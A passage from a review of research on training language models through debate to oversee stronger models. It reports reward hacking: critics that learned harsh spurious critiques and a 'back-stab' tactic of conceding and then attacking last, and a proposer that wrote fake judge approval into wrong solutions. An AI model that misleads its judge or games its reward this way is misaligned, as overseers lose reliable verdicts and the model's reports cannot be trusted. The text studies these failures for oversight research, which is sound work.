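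Researchers at Nvidia independently introduced almost the same loss under the name reward-aware preference optimization. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* that standard DPO is the special case in which the target reward gap is infinite.

Debaters became more persuasive when their training used the size of the judge's preference. After one round of training, Arnesen and colleagues compared several ways of turning the judge's probability into a reward. A debater trained on the log-odds, the form Radhakrishnan used, won 71% of its debates against one trained with standard DPO, but only 42% against one trained on the plain probability. The main experiment used the plain probability as its reward.

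### Offline self-play and online reinforcement learning

Arnesen and colleagues collected their data in two batches, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model writes new arguments after each update and the judge scores them before the next one. The first batch came from the imitation-trained model, and the second from the model produced by training on the first batch. They then returned to the imitation-trained model and trained it on both batches together. Each batch contained 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

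This is self-play, but the opponent doesn't change during a run. If a debater gets better at a tactic halfway through the final run, the training data gains no new speeches that use it, and no opponent learns to answer it. The first batch in particular resembles best-of-2 selection, except that training builds the preferences into the weights.

Training on old samples usually limits how much a model improves. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this on a similar Llama model with 8 billion parameters in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. On a mathematics test, the model scored 47.4% before training and 53.7% after DPO on a fixed set of samples. Drawing new samples every 100 updates raised this to 58.9%, and drawing them after every update did no better. On a standard benchmark for following general instructions, the win rate was 53% with fixed samples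 and 83% with fully online DPO. Arnesen's debaters trained on only two batches of debate pairs, and one pass through the first takes about 235 updates, so they were probably less persuasive than they could have been.

But training on old samples can also protect the judge from being exploited. In *CroCo* (2026), which tuned models to work better across languages, offline DPO improved the model and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed close to the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to online training letting the model find and exploit features that the reward model overvalued. In offline training, the reward model only scored samples drawn before training started. The judge in the Arnesen study scored a trained debater's arguments in the second batch and in the final tests, but only the second batch was used for training. The debaters therefore had only one chance to build on any weakness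 they had already learned to exploit, so the judge's reliability in that study is weak evidence of how reliable it would be in online training.

### More persuasive debaters and a more accurate judge

Arnesen and colleagues tested the debaters on 433 questions about stories that did not appear in the debates used for imitation. They compared versions of the model saved at different points in the final training run. The version before debate training won 31% of its debates against the others, and the fully trained version won 67%. When these two debated each other, the fully trained version won 82.5% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 270 Elo points.

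The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the fully trained debater debated a copy of itself than when the untrained one did (p < 0.000001). In this setup, learning to win also made debates more informative, even though nothing in the training rewarded accuracy and the judge had never trained on these debaters' arguments.

The effect is small and less certain than the p-value suggests. Four percentage points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts, so a p-value this low must be based on several verdicts per question or on the trend across many versions of the model. Repeated debates about the same questions show that the effect is real for those questions, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would vary with new stories.

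Training also made consultants more persuasive, raising the share of cases in which the judge believed them from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the consultants' high win rate limited how accurate the judge could be. A 50% win rate sets no such limit, so the lack of improvement here is better evidence that learning to persuade without an opponent did not help the judge.

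### Two harder baselines

In ordinary consultancy, which Arnesen and colleagues call single consultancy, the judge hears the case for only one answer. Debate could do better simply because the judge hears the case for both answers. The researchers added two baselines to find out how much of debate's advantage comes from this difference.

Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's probabilities from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer, "being lost and alone", a 60% chance after hearing the case for it, and gives the wrong answer, "losing his mind", a 55% chance after hearing the case for that. In single consultancy, the judge would accept the wrong answer whenever the consultant defended it. The second consultancy implies a 45% chance for the correct answer, so the average is 52.5% and the combined verdict is correct. Averaging cancels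 out a judge's general tendency to believe or doubt whoever is speaking.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and can compare them. The only differences from a debate are that the consultants never see each other's arguments and were trained to persuade a judge who hears one side. All three baselines use the same trained consultant.

The results below are averages over all the saved versions of each model. Arnesen and colleagues also split the questions according to whether the debater, before debate training, picked the correct answer when they let it choose a side:

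| What the judge reads | All questions | Debater picked correctly | Debater picked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate was 9 percentage points better than single consultancy, but 7 of those points came from hearing both sides and comparing them. Researchers who compared debate only with single consultancy would have credited all 9 points to the contest between debaters. On the easier questions, debate was practically no better than double consultancy, so most of the other 2 points came from the harder ones. The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both kinds of question.

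### Why rebuttal did little

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each player would expose the other's false claims. Double consultancy contains no rebuttals, but its judge accuracy came within 2 points of debate's. Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models for single-turn debates, in which neither debater can respond to the other. The judge was as accurate with these as with two-turn debates.

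In the Arnesen study, debaters trained on pairs of replies, but the replies made no measurable difference. Earlier studies with prompted debaters had found that later rounds added little, and Elasky and colleagues subsequently found the same when they removed rebuttals. Those debaters had never been rewarded for good replies, so lack of practice was an obvious explanation for their results, but it is less likely to explain the Arnesen result.

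Either the debaters did not write useful rebuttals, or the judge did not use them. A transcript in the paper supports the first explanation. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. In the second speeches, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, then mostly returns to their own case. These rebuttals don't help a judge who can't read the story, because the judge can't tell which accusation is fair.

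The judge may also be at fault. Carro and colleagues found that three-round debates helped people correct their first answers but helped most model judges little or not at all. But they did not vary the number of rounds, so their results don't show whether people were responding to the rebuttals or just to the two opening cases.

Arnesen and colleagues explain the success of debate in three other ways. The judge sees the evidence for both answers, which helps when one side has much more of it. The judge can also compare the two cases directly. Finally, having an opponent during training discourages debaters from using tricks such as confident claims without evidence. Such a claim may persuade a judge who hears nothing else, but it looks weak beside an argument with a good quotation.

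The one-turn models provide a direct test of this last explanation. With a single turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, because it reads one statement for each answer in both. The models differ only in their training, since the debater learned to win when the judge also read a competing statement. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant. An experiment with prompted debaters could not have found this effect, because it comes entirely from training against an opponent.

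Training also changed how the models argued. By the end of training, the two-turn debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this figure varied so much that it was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted text repeated its first. Quoting more shows the judge more of the story, which may account for much of the rise in accuracy. If so, the gain might not carry over to tasks where the judge can already see all the relevant information.

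To check whether the models had only learned to persuade one judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Across saved versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to persuade mainly the judge they trained against. But consultants' win rates also covered a narrower range, which alone would lower the correlation. Both judges were OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses, so the debaters' high correlation doesn't rule out tricks that work on both.

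### Why the two studies disagree about skill and accuracy

The results may be more compatible than they look. Radhakrishnan looked for a strong effect in plots and found none. The later study found an effect of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy per 100 Elo points. That would be easy to miss with 500 test questions, because the standard error of a single accuracy figure is then about 2 points.

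The number of rounds probably doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy also rose with skill in the one-turn debates that Arnesen and colleagues ran.

The judges are a more likely cause. Anthropic's untrained judge was only 6 points more accurate with the arguments than when it guessed from the question alone. A judge that gains so little from arguments may not gain much more from better ones. Anthropic's judge also favored stock phrases, so a debater could become more persuasive without becoming more informative. The judge in the New York study had learned from people's verdicts to express uncertainty, so a small improvement in the evidence could change its probabilities and therefore the debater's reward.

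The training methods also differed. Radhakrishnan's log-odds reward kept growing after the judge was nearly certain, which encourages a debater to make a winning case sound overwhelming. Arnesen's method compared pairs of speeches for the same answer and gave less weight to small differences. It is hard to say how much this contributed, because the two studies also used different models and judges.

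The debaters' behaviour differed most clearly in how much they quoted. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant throughout training at Anthropic but almost doubled in the later study. Claude 2 was a stronger model and may already have been quoting most of what was useful, whereas the later study's 8-billion-parameter model had more to learn. If better evidence makes judges more accurate in this task, training would help only where debaters start out quoting too little. No experiment has tested this explanation, for example by holding the number of quoted words constant.

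### What assigned sides leave out

Because both studies assigned sides, their debaters learned to defend a given answer rather than choose one. The two speeches in a DPO pair always defend the same answer, so the pairs don't provide even indirect information about which answer is true. A model trained on them can learn which argument for "losing his mind" is better, but not that "being lost and alone" is the better answer. Half of the training is practice at defending wrong answers.

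Of the two studies, the one by Arnesen and colleagues came closer to measuring a model's own answers, in a test used to sort questions by difficulty. Before debate training, they let the debater choose a side, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. The model had never been trained to answer questions this way, and they did not repeat the test after debate training. The judge's verdicts were 77% accurate, so a person who ran a debate would get better answers than one who asked the untrained debater to pick a side. Debate was useful here for checking answers, but the study does not show whether training on debates would have raised the 66%.

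The judge's accuracy can be used to calculate how much a debater would gain by arguing for the correct answer if it could choose its side. When two equal debaters argue and the judge is 77% accurate, the correct side wins 77% of the time and the other side wins 23%, so choosing the correct side would raise a debater's chance of winning by 54 percentage points. Each extra point of judge accuracy adds two points to this gain, so the 4-point improvement from training would add 8. But a model might fail to learn from this incentive, or it might find wrong answers that are easier to defend than the ones the experimenters chose.

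In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael likewise says that these studies make the supervisor more accurate, while the goal is to make the trained model more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list assigned sides among the features they changed in their training study, where the model writes its own solutions.

Letting models choose their answers also creates a problem that did not arise in either of these studies. With two options from QuALITY, one is always correct, so there is always a right winner. Two models that choose freely will sometimes defend different wrong answers, and the judge still has to reward one of them. Michael says researchers have barely explored how to choose between wrong answers in a way that moves the model towards the truth.

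## Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with an unconstrained critic

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters that choose their own answers, to measure whether debate training improves those answers. The answers did improve in their runs, even though the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. They published the results as an early illustration from an ongoing project.

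### The propose–critique–decide game

A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic assesses it, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. In the two-turn version, the judge decides straight after the critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer writes a rebuttal and the critic gives a final response before the judge decides. The game is zero-sum, so the critic gains whatever the proposer loses.

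Wells and colleagues also considered games in which each player presents a solution and the judge picks the better one. But two copies of a model often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. With a single solution, the players always have something to dispute, and the judge never has to choose between two different wrong answers.

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both roles. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. Wells and colleagues think stronger judges are worth testing because AI companies may want to use their most capable models as judges. Neither judge saw the reference answers.

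Two other kinds of run had no critic. In consultancy, the model defended its own answer, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues. The judge read only the solution, and its verdict set the reward. In RLVR, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. Wells and colleagues expected debate's results to fall between those of consultancy and RLVR.

### A training step and its cost

Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates on each, for a total of 512 debates. For each problem, the training program averaged the proposer's eight rewards and subtracted that average from each of them. It did the same for the critic's rewards. Each resulting difference, called the advantage, determines whether an update makes the corresponding text more or less likely.

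Suppose the judge accepts two of the eight solutions. The proposer's average reward is 0.25, so the accepted solutions have an advantage of +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25. An average over both roles would always be 0.5, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Over many samples, using either average updates the model in the same direction, but a separate average for each role makes the updates less noisy and seemed to help in the researchers' small tests.

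A four-turn debate requires six pieces of text, because each player also reasons privately before its first statement. Wells and colleagues limited each piece to 768 tokens. Each training step then used about 5 million input tokens, 2 million generated tokens and 4 million tokens for computing the weight updates, and cost about $2.50. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so testing four configurations three times each would cost about $3,000.

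### Better answers and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR. With the Qwen judge, the four conditions were too close to distinguish. Qwen had judged almost every solution correctly at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

Judge accuracy fell while proposer accuracy kept rising with both judges. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the fall was sharp after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions as training went on, but the change was slower and smaller.

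### How the critic learned to win

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. They call this the spurious-critique strategy. A typical complaint was that the solution was incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof". Most MATH problems ask for a final answer, so the critic could make this complaint about a good solution to almost any problem.

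In four-turn debates, the critic also learned to agree first and attack later, which Wells and colleagues call the back-stab strategy. The critic said in its opening critique that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution incorrect in its final response, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critics in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments could not have used this strategy, because they had only one turn and their prompts forbade them to concede.

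Both behaviours follow from the rules. The critic earns its reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge would accept all 100 without a critic. A critic that exposes every wrong solution and endorses every correct one wins 10 debates. If it also uses harsh language to persuade the judge to reject a third of the correct solutions, it wins 40. Once the proposer gets 95 right, an honest critic wins only five debates.

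A dataset that the proposer has nearly mastered therefore gives the critic a strong incentive to mislead the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a similar pattern. When models could overwrite the program that evaluated them, hacking succeeded most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

The critic also speaks last in both versions of the game. Letting the proposer speak last might only shift the advantage to the proposer, since rebuttals in the best-of-N experiments on Lean theorems mostly helped wrong proofs. Wells and colleagues suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The penalty would need a reliable way to recognise spurious critiques, which the Llama judge lacked. Wells and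 colleagues don't know whether such changes would produce a robust game or only lead to subtler failures.

Better prompts alone probably won't solve the problem. The debaters' prompts already included a note about seeking the truth, and the critic's behaviour changed in the same way with both judges. Wells and colleagues argue that prompts mainly affect how the debaters behave at the start of training, while the rewards and the order of turns shape how that behaviour changes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that critics dominated preliminary runs by writing at length, until the researchers imposed word limits.

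Adding more judges may not help much either. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven model judges assess debates between prompted models, and none of the methods they used to combine the judgments significantly improved accuracy. One study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If all the judges on a panel are swayed by the same harsh tone, the panel would still reject correct solutions.

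### How a proposer can improve under a failing judge

The proposer learns from differences in reward between its solutions to the same problem. A critic that makes every solution less likely to win can leave those differences largely intact.

Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions to a problem, five correct and three wrong. Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. These invented figures show the judge's behaviour before and after the critic learns its harsh style:

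| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge accepts a correct solution | 80% | 25% |
| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong solution | 40% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 72.5% | 51% |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.175 |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| Average advantage of a wrong solution | −0.25 | −0.125 |

After the change, the proposer loses more than 80% of its debates, and the judge is barely more accurate than chance. But correct solutions still win five times as often as wrong ones. Subtracting the average reward removes the overall drop in rewards, so the updates still favour correct solutions, though only half as strongly as before.

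In this example, the harsh critique cuts the odds of acceptance by a similar factor whether the solution is correct (from 4:1 to 1:3, a factor of 12) or wrong (from 2:3 to 1:19, a factor of about 12.7). A complaint that ignores the solution's content might well have this effect. A trick that worked better against correct solutions would do more damage, because it could make wrong solutions more likely to be accepted than correct ones and so train the proposer to give wrong answers.

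An indiscriminate critic can still stop the proposer from learning. If the judge accepts only 1% of correct solutions and 0.2% of wrong ones, it rejects all eight solutions about 95% of the time. All eight rewards are then the same, so every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. The critic does best when the judge rejects everything, so its training pushes towards this outcome.

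Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general rule for training with an unreliable judge. In it, J stands for a − b, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. If u is the share of wrong answers the model gives to a problem, then

du/dt = −η · (J/σ) · u²(1 − u)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J alone determines the direction of learning, and its size affects only the speed. In the table, J falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

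The σ comes from GRPO, a common algorithm that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With that division, the push towards correct solutions in the example would weaken by about 37% instead of 50%. Wells and colleagues only subtracted the average, which Gupta and Joshi note makes the signal exactly proportional to J.

Rad and colleagues tested the rule by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to program. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. A spurious critic mainly causes false rejections, which are the less harmful of the two errors.

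### Evidence from training with imperfect judges

Artificial errors are simpler than a real judge's mistakes. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of language models as judges. Three leading models then scored the results, and the researchers measured each judge's accuracy against those scores.

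The judges that agreed most with the reference models did not always produce the best results. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on the medical questions after training with Grok 4.20 as judge and 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B, but only 0.37 with GPT-oss-20B, which agreed with the reference models more than Grok did. Plesner and colleagues point out that training depends on how a judge scores competing answers to the same question relative to each other, which overall agreement does not measure. This supports the explanation for the proposer's improvement, because a judge can make many errors and still rank the proposer's solutions usefully.

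Their results also show that this tolerance has limits. The smallest trained model ended up worse than before training when the judge was LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the reference models. The 8-billion-parameter model also ended up below its starting level when Qwen3 8B was the judge, so a judge that agrees fairly well with the reference models on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training.

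None of these judges had to read arguments from a critic trained to mislead them. Plesner and colleagues kept the judges fixed and did not specifically test for biases that a model could exploit. Gupta and Joshi consider whether a model can exploit a judge's errors more important than how often the judge errs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model that can trigger a false acceptance may learn to do so until its real performance stalls or collapses.

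In the debates, the critic could trigger judge errors that lowered the proposer's reward. Spurious critiques act like noise in that reward, and the studies of imperfect judges suggest that the proposer can tolerate a good deal of noise, but this noise increases as the critic learns. The rule from Rad and colleagues gives the direction of learning at each moment but cannot predict whether J will stay positive as both players change. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a different model and a harder set of mathematics problems, and their proposer also kept improving for a time against a bluffing critic.

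### How much the runs can support

The published plots show results from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say their other experiments gave consistent results, but they had not yet run a larger analysis and make no claim about which method performs best.

They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. Before training, they revised the debaters' and judge's prompts to strengthen the correlation between the proposer's reward and the correctness of its answer. This probably gave debate a better reward signal from the start and may explain part of debate's lead over consultancy with the Llama judge.

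The experiment had no run in which the proposer trained against a critic with fixed weights, so it is impossible to tell whether training the critic helped the proposer or whether any critique would have done as well. This is a serious gap because a stronger critic added so little in the best-of-N results.

The dataset is also a problem because, according to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Qwen had already largely mastered these problems, both as a solver and as a judge of solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to fit a solution into the limit, which the model could have learned from any of the rewards.

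Qwen models have also improved on MATH problems with rewards that carried no information. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a subset of MATH by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

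Wells and colleagues used a newer Qwen model, which may behave differently, and they did not include a run with random rewards. Proposer accuracy might therefore have kept rising even if the judge had stopped favouring correct solutions. This would not explain why debate did better than consultancy with the Llama judge, but it makes rising accuracy weaker evidence that the reward was useful.

The judge's verdicts offer a more direct test. If p is proposer accuracy, A is judge accuracy and a is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, then the share of wrong solutions it accepts is

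b = 1 − (A − pa)/(1 − p)

Researchers can check whether a − b stays above zero throughout a run. On a nearly solved dataset, however, 1 − p is small, so a slight error in A or a can change the estimate of b considerably. A harder set of problems would make the test more reliable and give the critic more real mistakes to find.

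## Google DeepMind's test of debate training against reward hacking

In the Qwen runs, the critic learned to mislead the judge, and the judge's verdicts got worse. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported better results from training a more capable model on harder problems. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when they trained a critic alongside the proposer than when they trained the proposer alone. The proposer also reached slightly higher accuracy and maintained it. These results depended on a strict limit on how much the critic could write.

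### The game and its rewards

The trained model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It played both proposer and critic, using the same weights with different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the AIME, and the researchers kept half of them for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model judged a stronger one.

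Each player reasoned in private before writing its visible response. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic assessed it, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct, regardless of flaws in the solution's reasoning. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. For a solution that the judge accepts 75% of the time, averaging eight verdicts instead of using one reduces the reward's standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.15.

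The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set these rewards. For comparison, they trained the proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and ran RLVR, where the true answers set the reward.

Each batch trained both roles. For every problem, the training program picked one turn at random and trained only on that turn. If it picked the solution, it sampled several solutions and followed each with one critique. If it picked the critique, it sampled one solution and several critiques of it. Debates with a rebuttal had three turns, so solutions got only a third of the training.

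### Measuring judge hacking with the Matthews correlation

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. It uses the four possible outcomes of a verdict. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. The formula is

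MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. These invented figures for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, show how either player can lower it:

| | Before hacking | Proposer hacks the judge | Critic hacks the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 | 14 |
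| Correct, rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 | 56 |
| Wrong, rejected (TN) | 21 | 5 | 29 |
| Wrong, accepted (FP) | 9 | 25 | 1 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 43% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Accuracy understates the effect of the proposer's hacking, because most solutions are correct and a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right. The MCC falls by more than half, because the judge now rejects only 5 of the 30 wrong solutions.

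The MCC is also closely related to the training signal. If p is the share of correct solutions, q is the share that the judge accepts, and a and b are its acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, the formula becomes

MCC = (a − b) · √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

The sign of the MCC is therefore the sign of a − b, which determines whether training pushes the proposer towards correct answers.

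This link is looser in practice because the researchers calculated the MCC over many problems at once. A judge could achieve a good MCC by accepting answers to easy problems and rejecting answers to hard ones. But to learn from several solutions to the same problem, the proposer needs a judge that can distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

### A slightly higher peak that lasts

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off and stayed near its peak. The peaks on the validation problems were:

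| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The paper's claim that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap is based on these peaks. In unrounded figures, debate outperformed the judge alone by 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 percentage points. RLVR outperformed the judge alone by 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points, and 2.11/4.67 is 45%.

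This percentage is uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. Debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap if its true peak were at the lower end of its interval, or 66% if RLVR's true peak were at the lower end of its interval instead. The RLVR peak also comes from a single run.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. Choosing each run's best moment adds another small bias that would favour debate, because a run that stays near its peak longer has more chances to produce a lucky high score.

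The researchers consider sustained accuracy more important than peak accuracy. Finding the peak requires known correct answers, which are missing in the tasks debate is meant for. A developer training against the judge alone would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop. Suppose accuracy without a critic peaks at 73% and falls to 60% by the end of the run. With a critic, it peaks at 75% and ends at 74%. Debate then adds 2 percentage points for a developer who can stop at the peak and 14 for one who trains to the end.

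Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate used in the runs without a critic, so each update changed the model less. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly a proposer would hack the judge at the lower rate. Slower training is a less likely explanation for the higher peak, and both debaters seem to have stopped improving well before the end of training.

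The evidence that the proposer and critic stopped improving comes from cross-play, in which saved versions of one player meet earlier and later versions of the other. Cross-play is more informative than the win rate in self-play, which also stays constant if both players improve equally fast. In a run with a 100-word limit on critiques, the proposer improved against fixed critics until about 40% of the way through training, when validation accuracy also levelled off. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training.

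The researchers saw no clear cycles, in which players repeatedly abandon and rediscover the same tactics. However, they tested each version only against opponents from at most 5% of the training run earlier or later, so the test would not have revealed a late critic that had forgotten how to answer an early trick.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

When it trained alone, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if the judge or an opponent had already checked and approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge often just repeated the proposer's steps, and its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

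In one published solution, the proposer answers a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer notes that any of the first seven letters may still be in the pile, assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answers 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all combinations gives 704. The judge accepted the solution, in which the proposer follows the mistake with imagined approval from the opponent and the judge, then says several times that the answer is right.

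This kind of trick works on almost any problem, which may explain why training and validation rewards differed less under a model judge than under RLVR. The proposer earned much higher rewards on training problems than on validation problems under RLVR, but the gap was much smaller under the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap considerably for RLVR but only a little for the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn from a few exploitable problems to hack its judge on all of them, and adding more training problems would offer little protection.

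### What the players learned in debate

In the debate runs, the proposer did not develop the same hacking habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic conceded often at first but rarely by the end. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but this seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts.

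The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained with either prompt behaved the same way, because they were rewarded only for getting solutions rejected. Wells and colleagues had also found that a note about seeking the truth did not restrain their critic.

Some critiques worked as intended in the 2018 proposal. In one problem, the proposer had to minimise an expression, found a lower bound for one of its variables and assumed that the variable could reach it. The critic replied in a few sentences that a cubic equation would then have only one real root, when it needed three positive ones. The judge worked through the claim and correctly rejected the solution. The error was hard to see from the answer alone, because the proposer's value of about 15.86 was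 close to the true minimum of about 15.97. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the proposer's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie if this improves the proposer's solutions. By this standard, the critic's dishonesty is a problem only if it harms the proposer's training.

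But the proposer and critic share the same weights. The critic also earns rewards for misleading the judge, and those rewards change the model that would later be deployed, even if the critic's text is discarded. This matters because the team uses debate mainly to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for exploiting mistakes in its supervision becomes misaligned more generally. The study measured the accuracy of the proposer's answers, which would not reveal whether training the critic had made the model less honest elsewhere. Separate weights would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

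### Word limits on the critic

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and debate rules, judge hacking is the default outcome unless something restrains the players.

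To restrain the critic, Google DeepMind limited its visible response to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and a critic that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, so it could still search for an error at length before reporting it briefly. Accuracy and training dynamics were similar across the limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though accuracy remained stable.

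The limits handicap the critic, which has the advantage of writing after it sees the solution. It can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues think this advantage is partly useful because it rewards overwhelmingly convincing solutions.

The drawback of the 150-word limit is that some real errors take longer to explain. A critic that finds a subtle gap in a long argument may have to leave out detail that a weaker judge would need, and the proposer would then earn a reward for a flawed solution. The problem probably gets worse as the work under review gets longer, so a limit that suits competition mathematics might be useless for a large program.

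It may also be hard to choose a limit without knowing the correct answers. The win rate alone is enough to spot a critic that wins almost every debate, but not one that wins only a few more than it should. The researchers could rule out this smaller excess only because they knew the correct answers.

Output penalties can also have unexpected effects. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, rewarding them with simple measures of word overlap. Some models learned to copy the documents instead of answering. Adding a penalty for poor formatting, a common way to discourage gaming, raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 with text cleaning alone. The task and penalty differ from those in the debate test, but the result is a reason to check what a model learns from a restriction.

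### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

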